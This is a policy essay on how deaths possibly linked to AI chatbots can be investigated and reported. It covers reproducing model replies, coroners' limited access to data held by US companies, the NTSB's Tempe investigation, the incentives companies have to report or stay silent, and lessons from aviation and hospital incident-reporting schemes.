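Investigators can give the chatbot the same conversation again, but the result is easy to misread because the reply may differ each time. A language model builds a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. Each choice affects all the later ones, so two replies that begin identically can end with opposite advice.

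Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most likely token, the reply can vary. Computers round decimals, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can depend on how many other users' requests the server is handling. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same question 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different replies, which matched for the first 102 tokens (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). When they changed the software to make the arithmetic consistent, all 1,000 replies were identical. Developers can therefore replay an exchange exactly, but only if they have prepared for it.

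The investigator should rerun the conversation many times from the message just before the dangerous reply and count how often the new reply is dangerous. A single harmless reply proves very little, because dangerous replies may be rare and the developer may have changed the product since the death. If a dangerous reply occurs once in 200 attempts on average, 100 independent reruns have only a 39% chance of producing one, and 1,000 have a 99% chance. The developer's tests should have caught a fault that appears in half the replies, but one that appears in only one in 5,000 would have been much harder to find in advance.

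An investigator can rerun the chatbot to regenerate its next reply, but cannot learn from this what the user would have written after a better reply, or whether they would have lived.

### Leo Barber's death and section 101

All these tests require the conversation, which a coroner may be unable to get. Leo Barber, a 16-year-old from south London, died by suicide in November 2023 while under the care of mental health crisis services. Three months earlier he had used his Gmail address to open an account on a suicide discussion forum. Gritt, the assistant coroner, found that the forum had probably reinforced his decision and so contributed to his death. No AI model was involved, but a coroner who wanted a teenager's chatbot conversations could meet the same obstacle.

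Parliament had recently given coroners a new way to obtain such evidence. Under section 101 of the Online Safety Act, a coroner investigating a child's death sends a formal notice to Ofcom, which can require an online service to disclose what the child saw, how it reached them and how they responded. Baroness Healy explained why coroners needed this help in a June 2023 speech (Parallel Parliament, 2023), citing the death of a girl called Frankie Thomas. The story-sharing site Wattpad had failed to give the coroner material, on the grounds that it was outside UK jurisdiction. Wattpad risked a fine of only £1,000, whereas a company that defied Ofcom could be fined up to 10% of its global revenue.

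Gritt used section 101 to seek evidence from Google about Leo's online activity, but Google supplied none. It said that an American company, Google LLC, held the data and that US law prohibited it from complying. The police could examine Leo's activity only because his parents gave them what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Without the passwords, Gritt wrote, the investigation would have been "frustrated and incomplete". Even with them, Gritt could not find out what other material Leo had read on the forum, though his posts showed that he had read some.

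In October 2025 Gritt sent Google a PFD report. Gritt took no side on the conflict between the two countries' laws, but argued that inquests collectively reduce the risk of future deaths, so anything that blocks inquests increases that risk.

Google's reply, *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2025), is dated 3 December, a day before the deadline. Google cited the US Stored Communications Act, which prohibits companies from disclosing stored content except in limited circumstances, and believed none of these applied. It pointed out that Gritt had not suggested Leo found the forum through Google Search, and described at length how Search handles suicide. It said it was discussing access to data with Ofcom and the government, but gave no timetable and promised no specific change.

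Google listed other ways to get the data. Users can name someone in advance to receive parts of their account data after their death, but few 16-year-olds will have done so. Relatives can apply for a US court order, and Google offers them a template. That could work, but newly bereaved parents would have to start a legal case in a foreign country.

The Stored Communications Act is an obstacle, but it covers only part of the evidence. Google's argument was about stored content, and the company did not explain whether it could have supplied other records, such as when Leo had used his account. In a chatbot case, the Act would give a developer no obvious reason to withhold the chatbot's standing instructions, its test results or staff decisions about a release. Even the conversations might fall outside the Act's ban on disclosure, because the recipient of a message can generally consent to its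 disclosure. A developer running a chatbot is arguably the recipient, though the courts have not yet settled that question.

Ofcom's published figures do not include Google's refusal. According to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025), by 18 November 2025 Ofcom had issued seven of these information notices in draft and six in final form, and no service had failed to provide the information requested. In its letter, Google had told Ofcom that it could not comply with a formal notice "if one had been issued", which suggests that Ofcom never went beyond a draft. If so, a company can avoid being counted as non-compliant by refusing before Ofcom issues a final notice.

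A later release, Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), reports that coroners made 13 requests for information between April 2024 and May 2026, and that all were answered at least in part. One 2025 request came from South London and could be Gritt's, but outsiders can't check because Ofcom doesn't name the services. The release would be more informative if Ofcom also counted the requests it dropped after a company objected.

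### Attempts to close the gap

Parliament has since made it easier to keep a child's data, but not much easier to obtain it. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) explains that, since 30 September 2025, Ofcom has had to issue a "data preservation notice" when a coroner supplies the necessary details. The service must then keep the data, normally for a year. The Chief Coroner's guidance, *Obtaining information regarding the use of online services* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), advises coroners to act early because some companies delete data very quickly. Ofcom counted 119 requests for preservation up to the end of May 2026 and recorded compliance with every one. However, a company that finds no account may also count as having complied, so the number of children whose data survived could be much lower.

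The death of Julian "Jools" Sweeney, aged 14, led to a further change. His inquest in 2022 lasted less than half an hour. A police officer had asked TikTok for his data, but TikTok wanted a court order, which the officer couldn't get because there was no suspected crime of the required kind. His mother, Ellen Roome, campaigned for a change in the law and commissioned her own experts. In July 2026 the High Court ordered a fresh inquest, partly because inquiry into his social media use had been limited, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law* (2026).

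The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* includes the change Roome wanted. Coroners will have to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of the death of a child aged 5 to 17, unless no investigation is needed or the child's internet use is clearly irrelevant. Families will no longer have to know to ask. But most of the provision was not yet in force in July 2026, and it cuts the initial retention period to six months. Leo Barber's inquest ended almost 22 months after he died, so a coroner in a similar case would have to remember to extend the notice repeatedly.

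Neither reform removes the barriers created by the US Stored Communications Act. In Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill Debate* (2023), a minister said that the UK was already working with the US on them, but Google was still citing the Act more than two years later. Section 101 also applies only to the deaths of children, so it would not have helped with a death like Bowen Wan's. It is further limited to services that Ofcom regulates, which Ofcom said in 2024 include chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other. That probably covers ChatGPT but might not cover a simple companion app. Ministers have since said that they want to include all chatbots.

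Bereaved families want the law to require technology companies to volunteer evidence. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 football stadium disaster and the police cover-up that followed, would impose a "duty of candour" on public authorities and officials, obliging them to be open with investigators. In the Molly Rose Foundation's *Extending the Duty of Candour to tech companies*, a November 2025 letter, bereaved parents, charities and academics asked the government to extend this duty to companies covered by the Online Safety Act.

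They cited the Barber case and the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old whose inquest took 1,779 days to conclude. By their account, Meta supplied some evidence the night before a hearing and, only in the month before the final inquest, released more than 1,000 posts she had engaged with. It also refused to disclose research that its own witness kept relying on.

MPs approved the bill in July 2026 (Markson, 2026, *Duty of candour*), but the duty still fell on public authorities and officials. The bill reached the House of Lords on 16 July, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). In late October, PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) was still calling for closer examination of it. There is no sign so far that the campaign to add technology companies has succeeded.

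A British duty of candour could not override American law, so it might not have produced Leo's data. It would be more useful for obtaining a company's own documents, such as the research that Meta withheld. Companies would object that anything they volunteered in London could help someone suing them in California, and that, unlike a public body, they are entitled to put their own interests first. Those are fair objections to a very broad duty, but even a narrow duty to tell the coroner which relevant records exist would help, because a coroner won't ask for a classifier's scores without knowing that the company keeps them.

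### Who can interpret the evidence?

Most coroners are lawyers, and local councils pay for their courts. Hill Dickinson's *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests* (2026) warns that coroners will struggle even to identify a witness who can give evidence about a medical AI system, because different companies may have built, tested and deployed it. With ChatGPT, the company is easier to identify, but the employee it sends may know more about its safety policies than about how the model was trained.

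A coroner can instruct an independent expert, but the coroner's court has to pay, as it does if it adopts a report that somebody else commissioned. Sell-Peters and Staphnill (2026), in *AI in inquests*, write that inquests therefore often go ahead without an expert, even after complicated medical treatment. In one case they describe, a family's barrister asked for an expert on heart surgery, was refused for reasons that were not reported, and used ChatGPT to prepare technical questions for the surgeon. This seems to have done no harm, but the surgeon could correct a mistaken question. If the witness worked for the developer, the family would be relying on a chatbot to prepare questions for someone whose employer makes chatbots.

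If courts can't always afford expert evidence from a heart surgeon, they are unlikely to pay for a machine-learning specialist to rerun a conversation thousands of times. Even with funding, the specialist would need access to the version of the model that produced the conversation.

US lawsuits involve more money, but judges have little technical help of their own. They mostly rely on experts hired by the two sides, who tend to disagree, and a bereaved family usually has far less to spend than OpenAI. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert and make the parties pay, but in a 1993 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, only about one judge in five had ever appointed one. One judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists, which reported in 1998 that the evidence did not link the implants to the diseases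 the plaintiffs blamed on them. A similar panel could help the judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, since one set of tests might answer questions that dozens of families share.

Regulators and other public bodies have much more expertise. The figures below are approximate and come from the bodies' own statements in 2024 or 2025.

| Body | Staff and money | Main limitation after a death |
|---|---|---|
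| Coroner in England and Wales | No technical staff; local council funding | Must pay for experts |
| US federal judge | A few law clerks | Depends mostly on the parties' experts |
| Ofcom | Several hundred people working on online safety | Cannot get everything held in the US |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, not all technical | Must also supervise the whole industry |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | No legal power to demand evidence |
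| US National Transportation Safety Board | About 400 staff; $140 million a year | Covers transport only |

Coroners could borrow some of this expertise now. Ofcom can help them word a request so that they get a readable explanation instead of computer code. Under section 163 of the Online Safety Act, it can also write a report for an inquest into anyone's death, adult or child. By July 2026 it had not issued any, even though courts can't afford experts. Coroners may not know about the power, or may not have had a suitable case.

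The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would be better at examining a model. But developers give it access voluntarily, and might restrict that access if its staff began giving evidence against them at inquests. A statutory power to demand access after a death would remove that worry.

### What investigators found in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of the agencies that regulate transport. It can demand evidence but cannot issue fines or order recalls. Its investigation of a death in Tempe, Arizona, is still one of the best examples of how much a specialist body can learn about a fatal AI failure.

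On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a human operator behind the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings 20 months later in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her previous movements, so it could not predict that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not act for another second, because Uber had built in a delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking. Uber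 had also switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car.

The operator had been watching a television show on a phone, and the board named this inattention as the probable cause. It also examined why the company had relied on one person's attention. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier, rarely checked videos of its operators, and had no safety division. The board listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors.

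Other legal processes revealed much less. Herzberg's family settled with Uber within two weeks. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the operator eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. If these had been the only proceedings, the public might have learned about the operator's phone but not about the discarded movements or the one-second delay.

Uber also replayed the car's recorded sensor data through a later version of its software. It told the investigators that the new version would have correctly identified Herzberg about 4.5 seconds before the impact, early enough to brake. The company ran this test itself, but the method is a good model for checking a repair. The replay worked partly because Herzberg's movements up to that point would have been the same whatever the software did. In a conversation, each reply can change what the person writes next, so an investigator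 can reliably replay one moment but not the whole relationship.

The investigation was possible because Uber had the data and cooperated. The board routinely lets companies join the fact-finding as "parties" because their engineers understand the equipment best, but it excludes lawyers and anyone representing claimants. This keeps families out while the company helps establish the facts. The board writes the conclusions itself, but an AI investigator should probably also give the family's own technical adviser a role.

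### Do companies adopt the board's recommendations?

The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and says that recipients have adopted over 80% of them. This is far higher than the 37% implementation rate that organisations reported to researchers in Victoria, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the NTSB counts only recommendations it has closed and includes alternative solutions it considers acceptable. Many of the recipients are also transport agencies and airlines that deal with the board repeatedly and have good reason to maintain a good relationship with it. But the board itself judges whether each response is adequate and publishes the result, which nobody does for PFD reports.

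Adoption can take decades. After a crash in 1969, the board began calling for automatic systems to stop trains from colliding. Congress required them in 2008, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

The 2016 Tesla crash described at the beginning is a less encouraging example for AI. In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to prevent drivers from using driver-assistance systems on unsuitable roads and to better monitor drivers' attention. The other five replied, but in February 2020 the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Tesla had not responded in 881 days. US law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer the board but sets no deadline for private companies. Tesla strengthened its attention checks in the 2023 recall, more than six years after the board identified the weakness, and did so under pressure from NHTSA, which can order recalls.

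After the Tempe crash, the board made six recommendations, including that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing automated cars on public roads. NHTSA kept these assessments voluntary in the years that followed.

### An investigation board for AI

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, partly modelled on the NTSB. The closest the US has come is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 to study major hacking incidents. The board had no power to demand documents, but it still investigated a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service and concluded in a 2024 report that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft told Congress that it accepted every recommendation the board had addressed to it. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were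 investigating the hacking of American telephone companies. An AI board would need a statute that protects its members from being dismissed during an investigation, and the power to obtain evidence from reluctant developers.

The usual objection is that such a board could only make recommendations, and Tesla's silence shows that this is a serious weakness. A developer under commercial pressure might welcome the board's report but still release its next model unchanged.

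If the board could issue orders, though, it would be judging its own rules each time someone died. Because the NTSB does not regulate roads, it could criticise both Arizona and NHTSA after the Tempe crash. Companies may also speak more openly to a body that can't punish them, particularly since US law prevents plaintiffs from using the NTSB's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages. Plaintiffs can still use much of the factual evidence, which a bereaved family may need more than the conclusions.

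Cost would make it impossible to investigate every suicide in which a chatbot was mentioned as thoroughly as the Tempe crash, and investigators would often find nothing wrong with the chatbot. The NTSB investigates only a small share of road crashes, and an AI board could similarly pick a few deaths a year that seemed to involve a new or recurring failure. It would need strict privacy rules and the family's involvement, because its main evidence would often be the dead person's last private conversations.

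The board's weakness is easier to fix than the lack of expertise in coroners' courts. A statute could require developers to reply to each recommendation within a fixed time, as recipients of coroners' reports must, and require the regulator either to order the change or to publish its reasons for not doing so. The regulator could then enforce the findings against developers that ignored them, so the investigators would never have to.

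## How penalties and lawsuits affect reporting

A reporting duty requires a company to disclose information that others, including a bereaved family, may use against it in court. Some companies will weigh the consequences of reporting against those of keeping quiet.

### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a developer learns of a death it must legally report. Let *p* be the chance that someone discovers a failure to report, *F* the penalty for that failure, and *L* the extra liability that a report would bring, such as a larger payment to the family. Not reporting costs *p* × *F* on average and reporting costs *L*, so reporting is cheaper when *p* × *F* is greater than *L*. If *F* is $1 million, the maximum penalty in California or New York for a first violation, and *L* is $500,000, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeds one half.

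That is a high chance of discovery for a death that may have left no public evidence of a chatbot's involvement. A confidential settlement with the family makes discovery even less likely. And $500,000 is probably too low for *L*, given that a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a living plaintiff over social media addiction. If a report would add $5 million to the developer's liability, a $1 million penalty would not make reporting the cheaper choice, even if discovery were certain.

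The formula understates the incentive to report, because a developer whose silence is discovered will probably face the family's claim as well as the penalty. The expected cost of silence is then *p* × (*F* + *L*), and reporting costs less when *p* is greater than *L*/(*F* + *L*).

| Penalty (*F*) | Extra liability (*L*) | Chance of discovery needed, simple model | Chance needed if discovery also brings the liability |
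|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $500,000 | 50% | 33% |
| $1 million | $5 million | No chance is high enough | 83% |
| $15 million | $500,000 | 3% | 3% |
| $15 million | $5 million | 33% | 25% |

The larger penalty is close to the fixed maximum under the EU AI Act, and 3% of a big developer's turnover would be far more. But regulators rarely impose the maximum for a first offence, so a company's lawyers will assume a lower figure.

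Concern for reputation usually favours reporting, because the public tends to judge a cover-up more harshly than an accident. In the second row, if a report also cost the developer $1 million in lost business and a discovered cover-up cost it $10 million, the totals would be $6 million for reporting and $16 million for a discovered cover-up. The chance of discovery needed to make reporting the cheaper choice would then fall from 83% to 38%.

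Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery. If 30 employees know about the death and each has a 2% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^30, or 45%. With only five employees, it is 10%. A developer that wanted to stay silent would therefore tell as few people as possible. Legal protection makes each employee more willing to speak, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that many existing whistleblower laws cover only violations of the law. An employee who revealed that the company had ignored its own safety policy might have no protection. California's SB 53 has since added protections for some AI safety staff, but these focus mainly on catastrophic risks.

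The threat of prosecution for a false report, which Cruise faced, encourages honesty. But people who could be prosecuted for the death itself have a reason to stay silent, especially managers, who could go to prison even if their company would pay their fines.

The model leaves out a lot. Many people would report a death because they thought it right, and an early report may lead to a repair that prevents another death. A report also affects later lawsuits, since it proves that the developer knew of the danger. When the duty to report is vague, a company isn't limited to reporting or breaking the law, because its lawyers can advise that the duty doesn't apply. Lawyers may also influence the investigation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of technical investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence, and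 says there is no reason to expect AI companies to behave differently.

The model predicts that the first death reports regulators receive will tend to concern cases already covered in the news, and this prediction seems fairly safe. Once a family has sued, a report adds little to the developer's liability, and a failure to report is easy to detect.

### The reward for not looking

The deadline in Article 73 runs only from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a developer can avoid the duty to report, without hiding anything, by never finding out. Suppose careful monitoring would reveal 20 deaths a year and each report would cost the developer $500,000 in liability. Monitoring would then expose it to $10 million a year in liability, on top of the cost of monitoring. Keeping fewer logs also helps the developer because a family or regulator that learned of a death would have less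 evidence to use.

No AI developer is known to have cut its monitoring for this reason. Monitoring finds faults that drive away users and lose money, and logs can support a company's defence. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times depended on a record of the conversations. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two divisions in one hospital, found that some doctors in general medicine were wary of filing reports that might end up in court. In obstetrics and newborn care, where a family can sue until years after the child has grown up, staff worried about having no record to defend themselves with.

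Developers' public accounts of their monitoring are patchy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 companies. Six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, and four clearly described a way for employees to raise concerns internally. The companies may do more in private, and these frameworks are mostly about large-scale dangers. Automated monitoring also misses a lot. The paper cites a study of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Software should detect faults in the service itself more easily than a user's death.

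Legislators could remove much of the incentive to stay ignorant of incidents by changing what counts as awareness. The FDA treats a device manufacturer as aware of a reportable event once any of its employees is, so managers can't avoid the duty to report by making sure nobody tells them. An AI law could go further and treat a developer as knowing whatever reasonable monitoring would have revealed. It would have to define reasonable monitoring, or the parties would argue about what it includes in every case.

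A duty to keep records would stop a developer from benefiting by deleting them. The developer could keep model versions, standing instructions and safety flags for several years with little harm to users. It could limit full transcripts to conversations its systems had flagged as dangerous. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names doesn't reliably prevent someone from identifying the users.

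The cheapest remedy is a duty to accept reports from families. The developer would have to provide a contact point, issue a dated receipt and count its deadline from that date. If the form also sent a copy to the regulator, the developer's silence would almost certainly be discovered, which raises *p* close to 1 without more monitoring of conversations. This duty wouldn't help with deaths where the family never learns about the chatbot, so it can't replace the other duties.

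Regulators can also reward companies that look for their own violations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a "safe harbour", a legal protection for companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it. They could receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in some serious or bad-faith cases. After a death, however, the family's claim is often a bigger deterrent to reporting than the regulator's penalty, and a safe harbour from the regulator doesn't protect the company from that claim.

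### Pilots and air traffic controllers

The strongest evidence for protecting people who report comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had already reported a close call on a night-time approach to their company, which warned its own pilots. But there was no way to warn pilots at other airlines (General Aviation News, 2012).

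*Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, explained that many near-collisions had gone unreported before 1968 because the people involved feared punishment. The FAA had therefore promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near-collision, and to keep the report confidential on request.

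After the TWA crash, the FAA set up a broader reporting programme in 1975, but it failed. General Aviation News says not one report came in, while *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a light flow of information. Pilots and others in aviation believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had given it for an earlier study. In 1976 the FAA brought in NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to receive and analyse the reports.

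NASA staff could telephone the person who had reported, and then aimed to remove the name and other identifying details within 72 hours. They destroyed the original after 45 days. The FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved in the incident, not just the person who reported it. Reports began to arrive, and NASA's alerts led to repairs such as resurfacing a runway that was slippery when wet. The change suggests that people care about who receives a report as well as what protection the rules offer.

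Immunity had limits from the start. If a report concerned an accident or a crime, NASA gave it to investigators with the name included. In cases of recklessness or gross negligence, the FAA could not use the report but could punish someone on evidence it had obtained independently. The current rules also deny immunity for deliberate violations and to people who have committed another violation in the previous five years, according to Flying.

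Denmark has better data. In 1997 its aviation regulator had to release the contents of pilots' reports under a freedom of information law. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory, barred the authorities from disclosing reports, and banned prosecutions based on what people had reported. Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75% over the next two years, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003). The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and averaged about 3,700 a year up to early 2007.

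Because Denmark made reporting mandatory, confidential and free of punishment at the same time, nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The regulator was also describing its own system, without a comparison country. The earlier fall in reports is more informative because it followed disclosure alone. Reports also fell in the Netherlands, where air traffic controllers filed half as many after police prosecuted three controllers over a runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. But Flight International reported that there had been no such fall across Europe, so the effect may be strongest among people who know the colleague being prosecuted.

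None of these schemes protected people who reported a fatal accident. Denmark's covered only events that had not resulted in an accident or a more serious incident, and NASA sent accident reports elsewhere. The schemes are therefore evidence only about near misses. The AI equivalent would be a conversation in which the safeguards failed but the user survived, and the report would come from an engineer or a content reviewer rather than the developer itself.

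### Doctors and nurses

In *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, a survey of 211 cancer-care staff, 59.2% said they worried about legal action if they reported an error, and 28.9% lacked confidence that their report would stay confidential. Many also had practical reasons for not reporting. About a third said the form took too long, and nearly as many said they forgot when they were busy.

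Such fears have only a weak connection with how much hospitals report. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) compared reporting rates at English hospital trusts in 2011 with what their staff said in a national survey. Trusts reported slightly more where staff thought that reports stayed confidential (a correlation of 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and slightly less where staff thought that the trust punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). The correlation with whether the trust encouraged reporting was a little stronger, at 0.26.

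The study doesn't settle whether lawsuits reduce reporting. According to its summary, trusts with more legal claims per bed reported significantly fewer incidents, but its tables show no significant link with total reports and a positive one with reports of harm. Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, because a trust that injures more patients will have both more incidents to report and more claims.

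### When the organisation has to report

A nurse who reports a mistake and a hospital that reports a death face different risks, and there is much less evidence about hospitals. Some of the best evidence comes from Japan, which has two reporting systems.

Japan's older reporting system, which began in 2004, requires large teaching hospitals and some others to report accidents and lets the rest volunteer. In 2018 it received 4,565 reports, 4,030 of them from institutions that had to report, according to Japan Today's *Japan sees record number of medical accidents in 2018*. An undated overview by Kimura counts 275 compulsory participants and 718 volunteers. On those figures, about 28% of the hospitals supplied 88% of the reports. Teaching hospitals are bigger and treat sicker patients, which must explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. *Analysis of adverse events related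 to extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* gives about 1,300 volunteers by the end of 2021 but only 4,674 reports that year, barely more than in 2018, so the volunteers apparently joined without reporting much.

Japan's newer system is closer to the problem of fatal AI incidents. Since October 2015, every hospital and clinic has had to report and investigate any unexpected death that may have resulted from its care. The head of the hospital decides whether a death qualifies, much as a developer would decide whether it suspected a link to its chatbot. The simple model predicts that no hospital would ever report, because the system carries no legal penalty (*F* is zero) and families can use the hospital's findings in court (*L* is above zero).

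Professional duty, habit or concern for reputation evidently persuades some institutions to report when a penalty doesn't. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting*, a 2017 survey, found that 18.9% of the hospitals that responded had reported an unexpected death in the previous two years. The survey can't show what share of hospitals with a death to report did so, because nobody knows how many of the others had one, and fewer than one in five hospitals responded. It also found that hospitals which used complaints from patients and families to identify problems had more internal reports, which is a modest argument for making AI developers listen to families.

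Hospitals that report take a legal risk. *Medical Accident Investigation System of Japan in Malpractice Litigation* (Ohira, Makita and Takao, 2025) found 13 court cases in a national database that involved 15 reports from the newer system. Families had submitted 12 of the 15. Courts cited nine as evidence about negligence, and in three cases a report helped to establish it. In one of those three cases, the hospital's own report concluded that there was no medical reason for the procedure that led to the patient's death.

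Ohira and colleagues want the law to keep such reports out of court, because hospitals may otherwise avoid the system. That is plausible, but the study counted how courts used reports and didn't measure how many hospitals withheld them as a result. About half of Japanese malpractice cases end in settlements that researchers can't see. Interviews in *Factors contributing to under-reporting of patient safety incidents in Indonesia* offer some direct support. Health leaders said that hospitals sometimes recorded an incident internally but didn't report it to the national agency, and one leader wanted a law guaranteeing that reporting was safe for the hospital.

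### Immunity for a person and for a company

Several proposals would bring aviation's approach to AI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests that an approach similar to the EU's aviation rules could support Article 73. Those rules combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, remove names from reports, and establish a "just culture", in which staff aren't punished for honest mistakes but are for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) suggests that India protect companies from liability for reports made in good faith.

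The case for protecting employees who admit mistakes is good. An engineer who admits to setting a classifier's threshold too high gains nothing and may lose their job, while the developer and the public learn from the admission. Protecting the engineer takes little away from the family, who can still sue the company.

Immunity for the developer is much harder to justify. The developer decides how much to spend on safety and keeps the profit from spending less. If promptly reporting a death cancelled its liability, it could release a product carelessly and rely on the report to avoid paying the family compensation. Pilots, by contrast, have a reason to be careful even with immunity, because they are on the aircraft. American law already treats companies and people differently here, since a person can often refuse to hand over self-incriminating documents but a company can't.

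Removing names, which works well for pilots, would also work badly for developers. Airlines and pilots' groups would not support NASA's system until NASA deleted airline names and aircraft makes and models from its database. There are thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies run popular chatbots. A report that left out the model's name would also be of little use to anyone trying to repair the model or decide whether to use it.

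### Too many reports

If companies face a high penalty for missing a report and none for filing an unnecessary one, they will report almost everything. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly broad criteria in other fields have risked "drowning signal in noise", and recommend starting with a narrow set of harms. They also cite an estimate that handling compulsory reports of cyberattacks will cost the responsible US agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably greater.

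This could happen with chatbots. About 49,000 people a year die by suicide in the United States. If one in ten had recently discussed suicide with a chatbot, and developers somehow learned of every such death and had to report it, the regulator would receive about 13 reports a day even if no chatbot had ever contributed to a death. It could manage that number by asking for a one-page notice first and a full report only for a sample and for cases with a warning sign, such as a safety flag that nobody acted on. Requiring reports only for deaths that the developer thinks it caused would also cut the number, but companies would again be judging themselves.

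Officials may also misread report totals. In the early 1980s the FAA cited a fall in reported near-collisions as evidence that flying had stayed safe after the government dismissed most air traffic controllers. A consumer group then found reports that had never reached the agency's database. Moore (1987) recounts in *Aviation Safety* that the FAA had to raise its 1984 figure from 299 to 589. A rise can mislead too, because people may simply have become more willing to report. Denmark recorded 23 cases of private aircraft straying onto runways in 2002 and, following a safety campaign, 52 in 2003. The number fell to nine by 2006, which may reflect a real improvement.

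Excess reporting does the most harm when it concerns people who are still alive. After a death that a developer failed to prevent, courts and politicians may blame it for not calling the police, and OpenAI has since changed its rules on referring users. Suppose missing such a case would cost a developer $10 million and a referral costs $1,000 in staff time. The developer would then expect to save money by referring anyone whose chance of causing a death is above 1 in 10,000. At that threshold, 9,999 out of 10,000 referrals would concern someone who was not going to cause one.

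The developer's calculation leaves out the effects on those people. Strangers read their private conversations, and police officers may arrive at their door. In the United States, officers have sometimes killed the person in mental distress they had come to help. Users who hear about this may learn to phrase things to avoid detection by classifiers, which makes later deaths harder to prevent.

A law could correct the imbalance by penalizing careless referrals too. It could require developers to have a trained person confirm that a threat is specific and imminent, to send suicide cases to any available crisis service before the police, and to publish how many people they refer and how many referrals proved justified. Reports about a death are not urgent in this way, so they should have separate rules and go to a different body.

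### What families can learn

A family has a strong claim to see what a developer tells the authorities, because the report may contain the only technical account of how their relative died. The Japanese families who took hospital reports to court probably did so because they had little other expert evidence. Ohira and colleagues acknowledge this and say that any ban on using the reports should come with help for families to get other evidence. Families of chatbot users are in an even weaker position, since a hospital patient at least leaves medical records that an independent doctor can read.

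The public also has a claim, because other users may be talking to the same model and secrecy would leave them relying on a regulator that may be slow or timid. But neither the family nor the public benefits from reports that are never filed, and the Danish and Dutch evidence suggests that exposure can halve the number of reports.

Several legal systems avoid the all-or-nothing choice by protecting a document while leaving the underlying facts available.

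| System | What the law keeps from use | What others can still use |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation reports to NASA | The report, as a basis for discipline | In cases of recklessness, facts the FAA obtains independently |
| US hospital safety analyses | Analysis prepared for a patient safety organisation | The patient's medical records |
| US transport accident investigations | The NTSB's conclusions, in lawsuits for damages | Much of the factual evidence |
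| Japanese reports on unexpected deaths | Nothing | The whole report |

For a chatbot, the underlying facts would include the conversation, the model version and a record that a classifier had flagged a message the night before the death. The protection would cover the developer's own opinion, for example that it should have sent the message to a human reviewer. A family's expert could reach the same conclusion from the flag, but would have to argue for it. If this protection cut the extra liability from $5 million to $1 million, and the penalty were $1 million, reporting would become worthwhile at a 50% chance of discovery instead of 83%.

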